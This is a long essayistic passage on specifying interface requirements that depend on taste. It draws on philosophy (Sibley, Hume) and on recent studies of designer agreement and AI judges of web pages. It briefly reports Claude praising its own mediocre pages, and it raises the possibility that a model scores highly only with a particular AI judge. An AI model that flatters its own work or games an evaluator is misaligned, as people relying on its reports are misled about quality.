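Such an experiment would also need to measure ordinary inconsistency. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Most of the ideas came from an AI system, but participants did not know that one was written by a person and appeared in both rounds. The two ratings of this unchanged idea agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One person's rating would have had to move by about 4.4 points out of 10 to be confidently distinguished from noise. However, the weight participants gave to originality, clarity and the other qualities stayed stable, so people can change a verdict without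 changing their criteria. Shankar and colleagues had no such unchanged item, so some of the regrading they saw may have been inconsistency.

Zhang and colleagues also tuned their system to the first round of ratings and had it choose the ideas for the second. The apparent improvement vanished once they corrected for the change in how people rated the unchanged idea. This is a reason to be careful about turning someone's first reactions into permanent criteria, but not a very strong one. That change averaged only 0.44 points and was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the correction may have added noise.

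People can also confuse their criteria. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators judged chatbot answers over several rounds against criteria the researchers supplied. Over the first two rounds they became more familiar with the criteria but not clearly more accurate, and they kept confusing one criterion with another. If the dentist asks for "trustworthy" on Monday and "professional" on Thursday, she may have refined her standard or lost track of it.

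The studies from 2025 and 2026 support the observation that people's criteria change when they see outputs, but they don't establish that the later criteria are better. Until someone tests this on fresh outputs, it seems sensible to treat a criterion that emerged from a single preview as provisional.

### Whether some requirements are unknowable in advance

It is one thing to observe that people often find requirements by looking at a version, and another to claim that they could not have found them any other way. Brooks made the stronger claim. He thought it impossible for a client, even with a software engineer's help, to specify a modern product completely, precisely and correctly before trying some versions of it. A passage that goes back to Daniel McCracken and Michael Jackson in 1982, and that Sparrius (2013), in *Shall we spiral?*, quotes in a set of slides, says that users don't know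 their requirements in advance, "not even in principle". Together, the two arguments run roughly as follows:

1. To write a correct criterion, someone must know which versions would satisfy it.
2. For some properties, people can learn this only by trying a version, because they find it hard to imagine how software will behave when it runs.
3. Building and trying a version also changes what people think is possible, how they understand their own work, and often the work itself. Some of what they will want therefore doesn't exist yet.
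4. So nobody can write every criterion correctly before a version exists.

A good objection to the second premise is that a more patient interview would have drawn out the requirements. An interviewer who went through an ordinary Monday with the receptionist would soon have heard about parents and children, and an agent can now ask such questions for hours at almost no cost. Research on criteria drift also gives the objection some support. Eight of the nine participants in Shankar and colleagues' study said that EvalGen's suggestions, which a model had derived from the task's instructions, reflected the criteria they wanted. The dietitians in Szymanski and colleagues' study set precise limits for sugar, fibre and protein before they had seen any answers.

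However, all five participants whose criteria drifted were among the eight who had been happy with the suggestions, so people can evidently agree with a list that is incomplete. The dietitians left out mainly formatting and readability until they saw the answers, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to specify an interface through interviews.

An interviewer who can't get the dentist to explain "calm" will probably show her sketches or other clinics' booking pages. Her answers then come from looking at something, as the second premise predicts. But this also weakens the conclusion, because she doesn't have to look at a version of the clinic's own page. She could sort other clinics' pages into calm and cold before the agent writes any code.

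The third premise is harder to answer, because an interviewer can't draw out a wish that the user doesn't have yet. *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, a 1982 paper, gives an example from a text editor. The programmers decide to build the search command from an existing pattern-matching routine. Because the routine can handle wild cards, symbols that stand for any text, they add wild cards to the specification. Similarly, a receptionist who watches cancelled slots reappear on the calendar might start to want a waiting list that fills them automatically.

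A consultant who had set up fifty booking pages would have suggested a waiting list at the first meeting and warned the clinic's owner about patients who hoard slots. "Not even in principle" is therefore too strong for a booking page, because other clinics have already been through the changes that the third premise describes. The argument works better for products without predecessors, and Sparrius's slide applies IKIWISI to "unprecedented systems". Even for those, the argument shows only that the list of requirements will be incomplete. Some requirements can still be stated at the start, as the clinic's owner could have done with the rule that two patients must not end up with the same slot.

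In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) made a related argument about social policy problems, which they thought nobody could describe definitively. They called such problems "wicked", in contrast to the "tame" ones that science deals with. Most of a booking page is tame by that standard. But one of their reasons also applies to the clinic on a small scale. They argued that members of a society hold different values, so there is no undisputed public good to aim for, regardless of what people know at the start. Similarly, the clinic's two dentists have seen the same page and still disagree about whether it is calm.

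## Requirements that depend on taste

A requirement is taste-dependent if competent judges can agree on every measurable fact about a version and still disagree about whether it meets the requirement, as the two dentists do with the calm page. A competent judge here is someone who has looked at the page properly and knows what it is for.

Some requirements that people recognize on sight don't depend on taste. For example, once the clinic noticed that the calendar was hidden, nobody could dispute it.

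### Usability, convention and preference

People often call a complaint about an interface "a matter of taste" when it is about usability or convention. Usability is whether people can do the task. If four of ten newcomers never find the button, the page has a usability problem, whatever anyone thinks of its looks. Convention is what people expect. Patients may look for a cancellation link in the confirmation e-mail because other clinics put one there, and the clinic can ask them whether they do.

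Both are facts about users, although designers can disagree when they guess at them. *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) reports that designers who compared the usability of generated websites agreed only weakly, with an alpha of 0.308. Watching people use the sites could settle many of those disagreements, but it would not tell the dentists whether their page is cold.

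A mere preference comes without reasons. If the owner wants a green page because she likes green, she has given her colleague no reason to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) explains how Immanuel Kant distinguished such preferences from judgments of beauty. Someone who enjoys Canary wine doesn't think a person who dislikes it is mistaken, but someone who calls a thing beautiful expects others to agree. The dentist who finds the page cold because it looks like a bank's has given a reason, and she thinks her colleague should see it too.

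By these distinctions, "calm" depends on taste, but "trustworthy" does only in part. Whether the page looks trustworthy is a matter of taste, but the clinic can count the patients who abandon the form when it asks for their phone number. If many do, they may not trust the page.

The requirement "Every button uses the clinic's blue, #1F5F8B" does not depend on taste, because a program can read the colour code, although somebody used taste to choose that blue. A requirement that the page be "in keeping with the brand" does depend on taste, since a page can use the right blue everywhere and still look like another company's.

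Information density, the amount a screen shows at once, involves usability, convention and taste. If patients can't find the calendar among the notices, the page is hard to use. If they look for the opening hours at the bottom and find them at the top, the page breaks a convention. If a sparse version and a full one do equally well on both counts, some people will find the sparse one restful and others will find it empty, and further testing of the task won't settle which version is better.

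### Why a list of features is not enough

The philosopher Frank Sibley argued in *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) that no list of features is sufficient to give something an aesthetic quality such as calm. If he is right, the clinic could require pale colours, wide margins and few words and still get a page that isn't calm. Most of Sibley's examples come from art, but he meant the argument to cover furniture, buildings and faces too.

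Sibley begins by distinguishing two kinds of remark. Anyone with normal eyes and intelligence can tell that a painting is mostly pale blue, but it takes taste to tell that it is serene or lacks balance. By taste he means an ability to notice things, and he explicitly excludes personal liking. The philosopher Eddy Zemach objected that this is circular, because Sibley explains aesthetic terms as those that need taste and can explain taste only as the ability to apply them. Kulka, in *Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified*, agrees that the explanation is circular but replies that Sibley never promised a definition. People can tell terms like "serene" from terms like "pale blue" well enough to follow the argument.

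Sibley then grants that aesthetic qualities depend on ordinary features, so that a vase is delicate because of its particular colours and curves. Zemach thought this contradicted Sibley's conclusion, since a complete description of those features would have to be sufficient to establish that the vase is delicate. A score describes a piece of music completely, and a grid of numbered colours could do much the same for a painting.

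Kulka accepts the point about complete descriptions, which Sibley had denied, but adds that such a description fits only one work and its copies, so it gives no rule for judging anything else. The booking page's code is already a nearly complete description of the page. Once the dentist has approved a version, a program can check that later versions look identical, which helps protect a design she likes, but it can't determine whether a different page is calm.

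Sibley argues that features count differently towards delicacy than towards intelligence. Being good at chess can only count towards intelligence, and nobody could deny that a person with enough such abilities is intelligent. Pale colour and slimness are typical of delicate things, but they are equally typical of insipid ones, and a colour that makes one picture delicate can spoil another. Likewise, a page with pale colours, wide margins and few words may be calm or merely bland.

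Zemach objects that people who hear a friend describe a film often guess correctly that it is dramatic, or even that it is good, so an incomplete description must carry some information. Kulka accepts this for descriptive words such as "tragic" but not for praise. He observes that someone could ruin the Mona Lisa's smile while leaving more than 99% of the picture unchanged.

The Mona Lisa example shows that a list can fail badly, but not how often lists fail. Most pages with pale colours and wide margins may well be calmer than most pages without them. Sibley imagines a man with no taste who learns such rules and often says the right thing, though a slight change in the object could make him wrong at any time. For an AI judge of design, how often the rules fail matters more than whether they ever fail.

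Sibley also denies that a richer vocabulary would supply the missing rules, even one with a name for every shade and curve. Rules that connect aesthetic qualities with each other still leave a need for taste. The philosopher Monroe Beardsley held that things are aesthetically excellent by being unified, intense or complex, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this leaves no rule for what makes a thing intense. A clinic that defines "calm" as "balanced and restrained" has the same problem, because a tester needs taste to apply either word.

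The argument is compatible with rules about when a taste word does not apply. Sibley accepts that a painting of only a few pale bars on a fawn ground cannot be garish. Kulka goes further, arguing that words such as "ugly" and "boring" follow rules, so people can often state what disqualifies a work from praise. The clinic could require that nothing on its page flashes or plays a sound. This would exclude some pages that nobody would call calm, but a page that met the requirement could still be cold.

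Reasons can't prove that a page is cold, but they can help someone see that it is. Sibley describes how critics point at details, make comparisons, use metaphors and repeat themselves. The dentist might point to the thin grey lines between the time slots, compare the page to a bank statement, and ask her colleague to imagine it in cream. If he still doesn't see it, Sibley expects her to give up eventually and conclude that one of them lacks sensitivity, but offers no procedure for finding out which one.

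### Hume's practised judges

Two centuries earlier, David Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* looked to the people who judge for an answer. Hume noticed that everyone praises elegance and simplicity, but that this agreement disappears when critics discuss particular works. Both dentists want a calm page, so writing "calm" in the specification does not settle their dispute.

Hume thought that some people notice more than others, and illustrated this with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a barrel of wine. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everybody laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather thong. Practice and comparison sharpen this ability. Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of judges who have this ability, good sense and no prejudice.

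On this view the clinic should ask a few experienced designers. Hume himself asks how to tell such judges from pretenders, and answers that people can investigate this like any other question of fact. His wine story makes that look easier than it is, because the key in the barrel proved the tasters right. For writing, Hume relies on general rules drawn from admired works to provide that proof. But if Sibley is right, no such rule can establish that a new page is calm.

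Hume also thought the principles of taste were nearly the same in everyone. The evidence for this is stronger for some things than for others. *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment* cites figures for how closely one person's ratings match those of the rest of a group, where 1 is a perfect match: 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for natural landscapes, about 0.4 for architecture and 0.31 for artworks. Interfaces are designed objects, so they probably fall nearer the lower end.

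Hume expected some differences to remain even among good judges and blamed nobody for them. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty, one person likes simplicity and another ornament, and customs differ between countries. *Aesthetic concepts* (Eaton, 1998) mentions theorists who go further and doubt that a word such as "harmony" means the same in every culture. Hume also thought the idea that all tastes are equal seems plausible only when the things compared are nearly equal. If he is right, practised judges should agree when one screen is clearly better and disagree when two are close in quality or suit different temperaments.

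### Twenty designers and 600 pairs

*DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025) presents the kind of data that could test this. The paper opens with Hume's words "each mind perceives a different beauty", which in his essay express a sceptical position whose conclusion he later rejects.

The researchers took 100 descriptions of mobile screens and used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate four versions of each. Each set of four versions made six pairs, for a total of 600. Twenty professional designers judged every pair, choosing the better screen and rating it "better" or "much better". They could not call a pair equal.

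On average, two designers chose the same screen in 62.4% of pairs. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so the useful figure is how much of the remaining distance the designers covered:

> (0.624 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.248

The numerator is the designers' agreement beyond chance, and the denominator, 0.5, is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. The designers' agreement was about a quarter of the way from chance to complete agreement.

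Chance agreement depends on how often judges give each answer, so it isn't always 50%. In this study the designers chose the first screen 48.8% of the time and the second 51.2%, so chance agreement was 0.488² + 0.512², or almost exactly 50%. In FrontendBench, chance agreement was about 62%, so a raw figure of 62.4% there would have been barely above chance.

Agreement varied with the type of screen. The last column below applies the same formula.

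| Screen type | Pairs on which two designers agree | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| Forms | 72% | 0.44 |
| Lists, phone diallers, search | 66–68% | 0.32–0.36 |
| Terms, camera, media player, login | 54–57% | 0.08–0.14 |

Peng and colleagues suggest that designers agree more when a screen has a structured layout and an obvious main action. That fits forms, but a login screen also has an obvious main action, and the researchers had expected it to leave little room for variation. Perhaps versions of a login screen look so alike that designers have little to choose between. The clinic's page is mostly a form, which is encouraging, but the designers were judging which screen was better, not which was calmer.

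To learn why designers disagreed, the researchers went back to the 106 pairs that had split the group 10 to 10 or 11 to 9. Thirteen of the designers explained their choices, and GPT-5 sorted the explanations into four recurring trade-offs:

- **Density:** some wanted a calm layout with few options, and others a fuller screen that showed more at once.
- **Tone:** some found light, neutral themes trustworthy, while others found dark or saturated ones more premium or more serious.
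- **Imagery:** some liked the warmth of large pictures, and others wanted nothing to distract from the task.
- **Scope:** some preferred a single prominent button, and others thought such screens underpowered and wanted more features in view.

The dentists' quarrel would fit easily under tone. Nobody in these examples has misread the screen, and each side can give its reasons.

*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026) reports the same agreement figures for 20 people and 600 pairs, but describes the participants as ranging from students with one interface design course to people with design jobs. A defender of Hume might therefore reply that the twenty were not practised enough. More experienced judges might agree more, but *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) gives little support for this. In that study, ten professionals with four to ten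 years' experience ranked AI-generated posters, logos and other graphics, and their alpha for overall preference was about 0.19.

### Noise, near-ties or stable differences

Designers might disagree because they choose carelessly, because the two screens are about equally good, or because they want different things.

Carelessness can't be the whole explanation. If all twenty designers had chosen at random, about half of the 600 pairs would have split 10 to 10 or 11 to 9. Only 106 did, so the group has some preferences in common. The professionals in *TASTE* also agreed more than random rankings would on all nine of their criteria. The signal of agreement was about twice as clear for typography and the correct placement of elements as for colour harmony, which suggests that people agree more when a criterion is closer to a checkable fact.

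Individual designers may still be inconsistent, which researchers can measure by asking people to rate the same things twice. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people's two ratings of how dominant a face looked had a correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.37 between different people's ratings. Much of the disagreement between people was therefore stable. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* reports that people agreed less with their own earlier ratings, at 0.49, and that 59% to 75% of the stable variation was personal rather than shared.

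*DesignPref* has no such repeat. When its thirteen designers returned to the contested pairs, they kept 92.7% of their choices, but they could see their earlier choices, which probably made them less likely to change them.

Near-ties were probably common. Both screens in a pair answered the same request, and designers had to pick one even if they thought the two were equal. Three quarters of the choices were mild. Mild choices matched the majority 66.9% of the time and strong ones 77.7%, and designers also agreed more on the types of screen where they made more strong choices. Hume would have predicted roughly this. Yet more than a fifth of the strong choices went against the majority, which is hard to explain by near-ties alone, although some designers called almost every preference strong.

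The first evidence of stable differences between designers comes from an attempt to predict their individual choices. Peng and colleagues trained a model on 360 comparisons by one designer, and it correctly predicted that designer's choices on new pairs 60.16% of the time. The same model trained on everyone's comparisons, 20 times as many, was right 57.45% of the time. We would expect the personal model to do better, even with far less data, if designers have tastes of their own.

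The gap is small, however, and a personal model that ignored the strength of preferences scored only 57.24%. Both approaches also did much worse than always choosing the majority's favourite, which would have been right about 70% of the time, based on the shares of mild and strong choices that matched the majority. The pooled model failed mainly because it could not predict what most designers liked, so its score is little help in estimating how much ignoring individual taste reduces accuracy.

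The 2026 paper has better evidence. Peng and colleagues repeatedly split the screen descriptions into two random halves and compared the reasons each person gave in each half. People who put readability ahead of polish in one half tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.92. The correlation was 0.84 for simplicity against completeness, but only 0.53 for light against dark themes, a figure typically based on just seven people. These correlations measure how consistently people explained themselves, and some people may simply repeat favourite phrases.

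The researchers then inferred the preferences of 12 new users from eight comparisons each, and used those preferences to select interfaces for further requests. The users preferred these interfaces to ones based on general design guidelines, and even to ones based on their own written preferences. Careless choices would not have predicted what users liked on new screens. The result also fits the idea that people recognise what they like more easily than they can describe it.

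All three explanations therefore seem partly right. Without blind repeats of the same comparisons, nobody can say how much of the disagreement each accounts for.

### Whose taste the requirement must name

The clinic can reduce noise by asking more people or asking the same people again, and in a near-tie it can release either version. But if two people consistently want different things, asking more questions won't resolve the disagreement. The requirement "the page feels calm" therefore has to specify who must find it calm, just as "the page loads quickly" has to specify a phone and connection.

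The owner could name herself. The test oracle is then clear, but a tester can't apply it without her, so she has to look at every version. That is reasonable for one booking page and impractical for a company with hundreds of screens. She could instead name a panel of designers, as Hume would probably advise, or a group of patients:

> At least 35 of 50 patients who see the page for the first time describe it as "calm" rather than "cold".

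This version meets the three conditions for a criterion that the clinic can fix in advance. It is also consistent with Sibley, because it measures people's reactions and lists no features. The patients do not have to agree with each other. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, individuals' beauty ratings for pictures had an average correlation of only 0.40, but the average ratings from two random halves of the group had a correlation of 0.976.

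A standard formula estimates how reliable the average of k judges is when the typical correlation between two of them is r:

> k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r is the 0.248 from *DesignPref*, reliability is 0.62 with five judges, 0.87 with twenty and 0.94 with fifty. Two panels of five could easily rank the same two versions differently. Judgments from fifty patients are much more consistent, but fifty patients take longer to recruit, and the clinic would need to ask again after any large change to the design. An average can also hide a group that matters. If the 15 patients who call the page cold are mostly afraid of dentists, the clinic may want to name nervous patients in the criterion.

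Hume gives a reason to choose patients over designers or dentists. He held that a critic must judge a speech from the position of its intended audience, and the booking page is meant for patients. Once the requirement names them, the two dentists' disagreement about whether the page is calm becomes a disagreement about how patients will react, which the clinic can test. The owner may still insist on a page that she finds calm herself, since it represents her practice, but then only she can test it.

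## Rubrics and AI judges in place of human taste

An agent can produce a dozen versions of the booking page overnight, but the owner has to find time to look at them, and a panel of fifty patients takes even longer. An AI judge, a model that scores or compares pages in place of a person, could evaluate all twelve in minutes.

The argument for using an AI judge starts from the patterns in people's preferences, which exist even if nobody can list them all. A model could learn these patterns from thousands of examples of people's choices or from a rubric, a written list of qualities with descriptions or scores. Its predictions would sometimes be wrong, but so would those of anyone else the clinic might ask. If the model is wrong no more often than a hired designer and costs a few cents a page, the clinic has little reason to hire the designer.

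Sibley's view of taste is compatible with using rubrics, since he accepted that someone without taste could often give the right verdict by following rules. A rubric may be enough for a clinic that only wants to reject the worst of twelve versions.

### How much taste designers share

In the TASTE study, Zhu and colleagues found regularities in the designers' rankings despite their low agreement. For each request, five designers ranked the same four images on one criterion. The majority vote can be circular, with most designers preferring A to B, most preferring B to C, and most preferring C to A. Random rankings would produce such circles for about 21% of requests, but the designers' rankings produced them for between 6% and 15%, depending on the criterion.

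Zhu and colleagues infer that designers share a weak common order of preference, with some individual noise, rather than falling into camps with rival tastes. The evidence for a common order is good, but the low figures can't rule out two camps. If three of the five designers shared one taste and two shared another, the larger camp would win every vote, and the majority preferences could never form a cycle. Peng and colleagues also found stable differences in how people explained their choices, which suggests that noise doesn't account for all of the disagreement. A model can therefore learn some general preferences, but it may also need information about whose taste it is predicting.

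Existing models had learned little of the general part of designers' taste. Zhu and colleagues tested six general models that accept images and three specialised image-scoring models. The best matched the majority of designers on 54.3% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Many of the general models' choices depended on which image came first. A small model trained on the designers' choices did better, at 61.1%.

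The researchers compare this with 74.1%, the rate at which a single designer matches the majority, which makes the trained model look far behind. But the 74.1% counts each designer's own vote as part of the majority. The designers were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split 4 to 1 on 36.1%, and split 3 to 2 on 46.6%. Suppose we compare each designer with only the other four, and count a tie among those four as half a match. In a 4–1 split, four of the five designers match the others. In a 3–2 split, three designers face a tie and two are outvoted, which gives an average of 0.3. The expected rate is then

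> 0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.3 ≈ 0.60

By this measure, the trained model did about as well as another designer from the same panel would have. The comparison is rough, since the model had to match a majority of five designers rather than four, and none of the images were working interfaces. The result is still good evidence that a model can replace a single designer, though mostly because a single designer predicts the others' preferences poorly.

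### Anthropic's generator and evaluator

A rubric is much easier to obtain than thousands of rankings. In March 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which one of its staff used a rubric to get better front-end designs from Claude, the company's model. On its own, Claude produced pages that worked but had safe, predictable layouts. It also tended to praise its own pages even when a person would call them mediocre.

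The author therefore divided the work between two agents. A generator wrote a page from a short prompt. A separate evaluator opened the page in a browser, moved around it, took screenshots, scored it and wrote a detailed critique, which the generator used for the next version. Both agents had the same four criteria:

- **Design quality:** whether colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole with a mood of its own.
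- **Originality:** whether the page shows deliberate choices, rather than templates and telltale signs of AI such as purple gradients over white cards.
- **Craft:** whether the spacing, type sizes, colours and contrast are technically sound.
- **Functionality:** whether people can understand the page, find the main actions and complete tasks without guessing.

Claude already did well on craft and functionality, so the author gave more weight to the other two criteria. The author calibrated the evaluator with examples that included detailed scores, which brought its judgements closer to the author's own preferences and reduced drift between rounds. Each run had 5 to 15 rounds and took up to four hours. After each evaluation, the generator had to decide whether to refine the current design or, if the scores weren't improving, try a completely different one.

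Scores rose over the rounds and then levelled off, and the author found the later versions better on the whole. In one run, the task was to build a website for a Dutch art museum. The ninth version was a polished, dark landing page, much as the author had expected. The tenth replaced it with a three-dimensional room that had a checkered floor, paintings on the walls and doorways leading to other galleries. The author had never seen Claude make such a leap in a single attempt.

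But the author regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one, and the designs tended to become more complicated as the rounds went on. The rubric's statement that the best designs are "museum quality" also had the side effect of making different pages look more alike.

The generator could read the rubric, so the rubric was an instruction as well as a test. Even in the first round, before the evaluator had given any feedback, pages were noticeably better than those made without the rubric. Some of the improvement therefore came from telling the generator what to aim for, and the experiment did not measure how much the judging added.

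The same person wrote the criteria, scored the examples and assessed the results, without a blind comparison, so the experiment is best read as an attempt to automate one person's taste. The clinic would have to write its own rubric, since having to find the right doorway would hardly calm a nervous patient looking for an appointment.

### What a rubric does to agreement

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *WEBDEVJUDGE*, measured how closely AI judges match human preferences. They took requests from a public site where users ask for a web page or app, see two models' attempts and vote for one. Annotators with a software engineering background then labelled 654 pairs of attempts, marking either the better one or a tie.

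To help the annotators, the researchers broke each request down into yes-or-no tests. These covered what the user intended, the static quality of the page, and how it behaved in use. They compared agreement between annotators with and without this rubric:

| | Without the rubric | With the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Ties allowed | 65.0% | 92.0% |
| Ties left out | 91.3% | 95.5% |

The second row suggests that the rubric improved agreement in the first row mainly by giving annotators a common rule for when two pages count as equal. When both annotators picked a winner, they nearly always picked the same one even without the rubric. The two columns also come from different samples, of 100 pairs and 50 pairs, so differences between the pairs may explain some of the rise.

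A shared rule helps anyone who needs consistent labels, but it can make people agree by narrowing the question. The two dentists could both mark every item on a checklist of colours and margins as met, while one of them still finds the page cold.

The original votes may show the same problem. Without the rubric, annotators agreed with the user who had requested the page on only 53% of pairs, or 77.4% excluding ties. Li and colleagues warn that the users' votes may reflect subjective bias, which is a reasonable concern for a benchmark of functionality, but the user's bias may be the one that counts when a requirement depends on taste. The comparison with users covers only labels made without the rubric, so it can't show whether the rubric moved annotators closer to what users wanted or further from it.

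Human experts agreed with the rubric-based labels on 84.6% of pairs. The best model, GPT-4.1, agreed with them on 70.3% when it compared the two attempts directly and 60.9% when it scored each one separately. Always giving the most common label would have been right 42% of the time. In direct comparisons, the models did about as well without a rubric, when asked only which attempt was better.

GPT-4.1 also gained little from seeing the page. It reached 69.6% from the code alone but only 60.6% from a screenshot alone. Relying on code may be sensible for an app with many functions, because code shows a lot about whether a feature exists, but it seems poorly suited to judging whether a page feels calm.

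An agent reached only 60.6%, even though it used the pages as a visitor would, clicking and typing. It planned its tests, carried them out and summarised the results, and mistakes at each stage added up. In a separate set of 502 single checks, the agent recognised 70% of the features that worked, often missing the rest because it couldn't operate the page. GPT-4.1, reading only the code, recognised 90% of them but more often accepted features that didn't work.

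### What newer judges notice

These figures are for models from 2025, and judges have improved since. Qiao and colleagues also had the automated judge in JoyFrontBench compare applications with each other, and it gave the same verdict as the human reference on 13 of 15 tasks. The sample is small and the benchmark is built around stated requirements, so the result is encouraging mainly for judgements about function.

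*AUV-BENCH* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of how well AI models judge the look of a web page. Professional designers rated 1,395 pages from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as colour, typography and consistency of style. Leading models' scores correlated with the designers' ratings at 0.50 to 0.57, where 1 would mean the same ranking. A judge like that could probably tell a good page from a bad one, but it would be much less reliable at choosing between two decent versions of the same page.

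The researchers then planted defects in some of the pages, such as altered spacing or type sizes. They gave a model both versions of a page, and it had to identify the worse one, the kind of defect, and its location. The leading models picked the worse version between 61% and 91% of the time, but the best of them, Claude Opus 5, got the full diagnosis right in only 24.7% of cases. The measure is strict, since one missed or wrongly marked region counts as failure. Even so, telling a designer that the gap above the calendar is too wide is much more useful than saying "something is off."

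Accurate diagnosis matters in any loop like Anthropic's, where a generator acts on an evaluator's critique. Deng and colleagues asked the models to repair the defective pages with and without their own diagnoses. For three of the models, correctly diagnosing the kind of fault raised the repair rate by 9 to 24 percentage points. A wrong diagnosis lowered the repair rate of one of the three, Kimi-K3, by 17.5 points.

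Scores can also be too coarse to reflect a defect. Two of the models, Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.8-Max, scored pages before and after the researchers damaged them, and gave the same overall score in 83.5% and 86.4% of cases, respectively. Neither was among the best at diagnosis, and designers might also leave a score out of 5 unchanged for a small fault. But a clinic that wants to know whether an edit made its page worse would do better to have a judge compare the two versions side by side than to check for a lower score.

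Judging usability is different because the judge can sometimes rely on evidence of what happened to a user. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*, Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents play customers of banks and fashion shops and suggest improvements to the websites. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each suggestion was useful. It accepted too many suggestions, including 43% of those that human experts had rejected. After the researchers added one sentence asking it to be more conservative, its agreement with the experts (kappa) rose from 0.40 to 0.48. The newer GPT-5.5 reached 0.59.

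The three experts agreed with each other at 0.72, so GPT-5.5 seems to have got about four fifths of the way from chance to human agreement. But the experts' agreement was only 0.38 when they first judged the suggestions independently, and it rose to 0.72 after they discussed their differences and changed nine labels. GPT-5.5 took no part in that discussion, which makes its result more impressive. However, the experts judged only 43 suggestions, so two or three different verdicts could account for the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

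Anyone who relies on an AI judge should check it against human judgments, even if only on a small sample. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) cites an analysis of text-generation research in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used an AI judge explicitly did so. In the paper's own experiments, AI judges were reliable on average and most changes to their set-up made little difference, but those judges were rating text, not interfaces.

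*DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) illustrates the risk of relying on an AI judge alone. The benchmark used a single AI judge to score award-winning posters, packaging and other designs alongside images that six models had made from the same briefs. All six models scored below the award winners on originality, but one of them, ArtArk, scored above the winners overall. The project's code is in an online account under ArtArk's name. The judge was not told which images had won awards, but without designers' judgments of the same images, it is hard to tell whether ArtArk makes better designs than the winners or only designs that this judge scores highly. *FigmaEval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that design interfaces, reduces this risk by checking its rubric against blind comparisons by professional designers.

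Choubey, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, went further and made each automatic signal pass an entrance test before they used it to train a model. A signal had to satisfy four conditions:

- It agreed with experts on at least 85% of the pairs where it showed a clear difference.
- In at least 90% of test cases, it fell when someone damaged the relevant part of a page and recovered after the repair.
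- It preferred a page built to fool it over one that experts liked in at most 20% of trials.
- It gave the same answer at least 90% of the time when the researchers repeated the measurement.

Seven of 16 measurements taken from the page passed, as did six of ten rubric qualities that AI judges scored. A signal can reach 85% only where experts clearly share a preference, so the signals that pass probably measure the parts of design that depend least on taste. The clinic could therefore sensibly let an AI judge handle the qualities that pass such a test and leave the rest to the owner or her patients.

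### Predicting one person's taste

If a requirement depends on the owner's own taste, an AI judge trained on designers' general preferences is of limited use to her. Some newer systems are designed to predict how a particular person would respond.

In *PerceptUI*, Bougie, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on people's answers to questions about interfaces, together with short descriptions of the people. For each answer, a larger model wrote an explanation of why it suited that person better than the alternatives, and the smaller model learned to produce both the explanation and the answer. When tested on people's ratings of how websites looked, on a scale from 1 to 9, the smaller model predicted the exact rating 43.5% of the time and was off by 0.88 points on average. The personal descriptions helped, since replacing them with a generic one reduced the share of exact predictions to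 35.5%.

One of the less solid results comes from a test on pairs of designs where an experiment with real users had already established which was more effective. Bougie and colleagues report that their model picked the more effective design 62.1% of the time when that design was shown first and 86.4% of the time when it was shown second. At those rates, the model must have been right in both orders for at least 48.5% of pairs, but the paper gives 44.3%. At least one of the three figures must be wrong, so the result deserves little weight until someone corrects it.

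The system also works only from screenshots, so it can't detect that a form loses a patient's details when she goes back a step. In a test of written critiques, it scored 0.54 for quality, above the other automatic methods but well below human designers, who scored 0.75. Its creators recommend it for screening early designs before real users try them, which seems reasonable.

Peng and colleagues' system infers a new user's tastes from eight comparisons, which take two or three minutes, by finding earlier participants who chose similarly. In a test on existing data, it predicted a person's choices correctly 61.1% of the time before it had any of that person's answers and 62.05% after eight, so nearly all of its accuracy came from tastes people shared. GPT-5.2 reached 56.8% from the same eight examples.

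The system that had learned from the eight comparisons had a clearer advantage in the live study with 12 new users. For each request, a model generated 16 interfaces. The system and an AI judge that had read the user's written description of their preferences each chose from these 16. Across all comparisons in the study, the system's choices won 60.4% of the time and the judge's won 50.9%.

The system that used a person's eight choices did better than the judge that used their own description, but it could also draw on 12,000 earlier judgements that the other judge did not have. The study included no version that used those judgements without the person's eight choices, so tastes that people share may explain much of the advantage here too. Either way, the clinic's owner should choose between a few real pages before she writes a long description of what she likes, and a judge that has seen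 many people's choices is likely to be a better guide than one that relies on her description.

### Limits, moving standards and gaming

Some critics of AI judges argue that human disagreement limits how accurate the judges can be. It does, because no judge can agree with all five designers when they split 3 to 2, and a designer the clinic hired would face the same limit. But current AI judges are still some way below it. Zhu and colleagues calculate that a judge that was right on every clear majority and guessed at random on the 3–2 splits would score 76.7% on their data, compared with 61.1% for their trained model.

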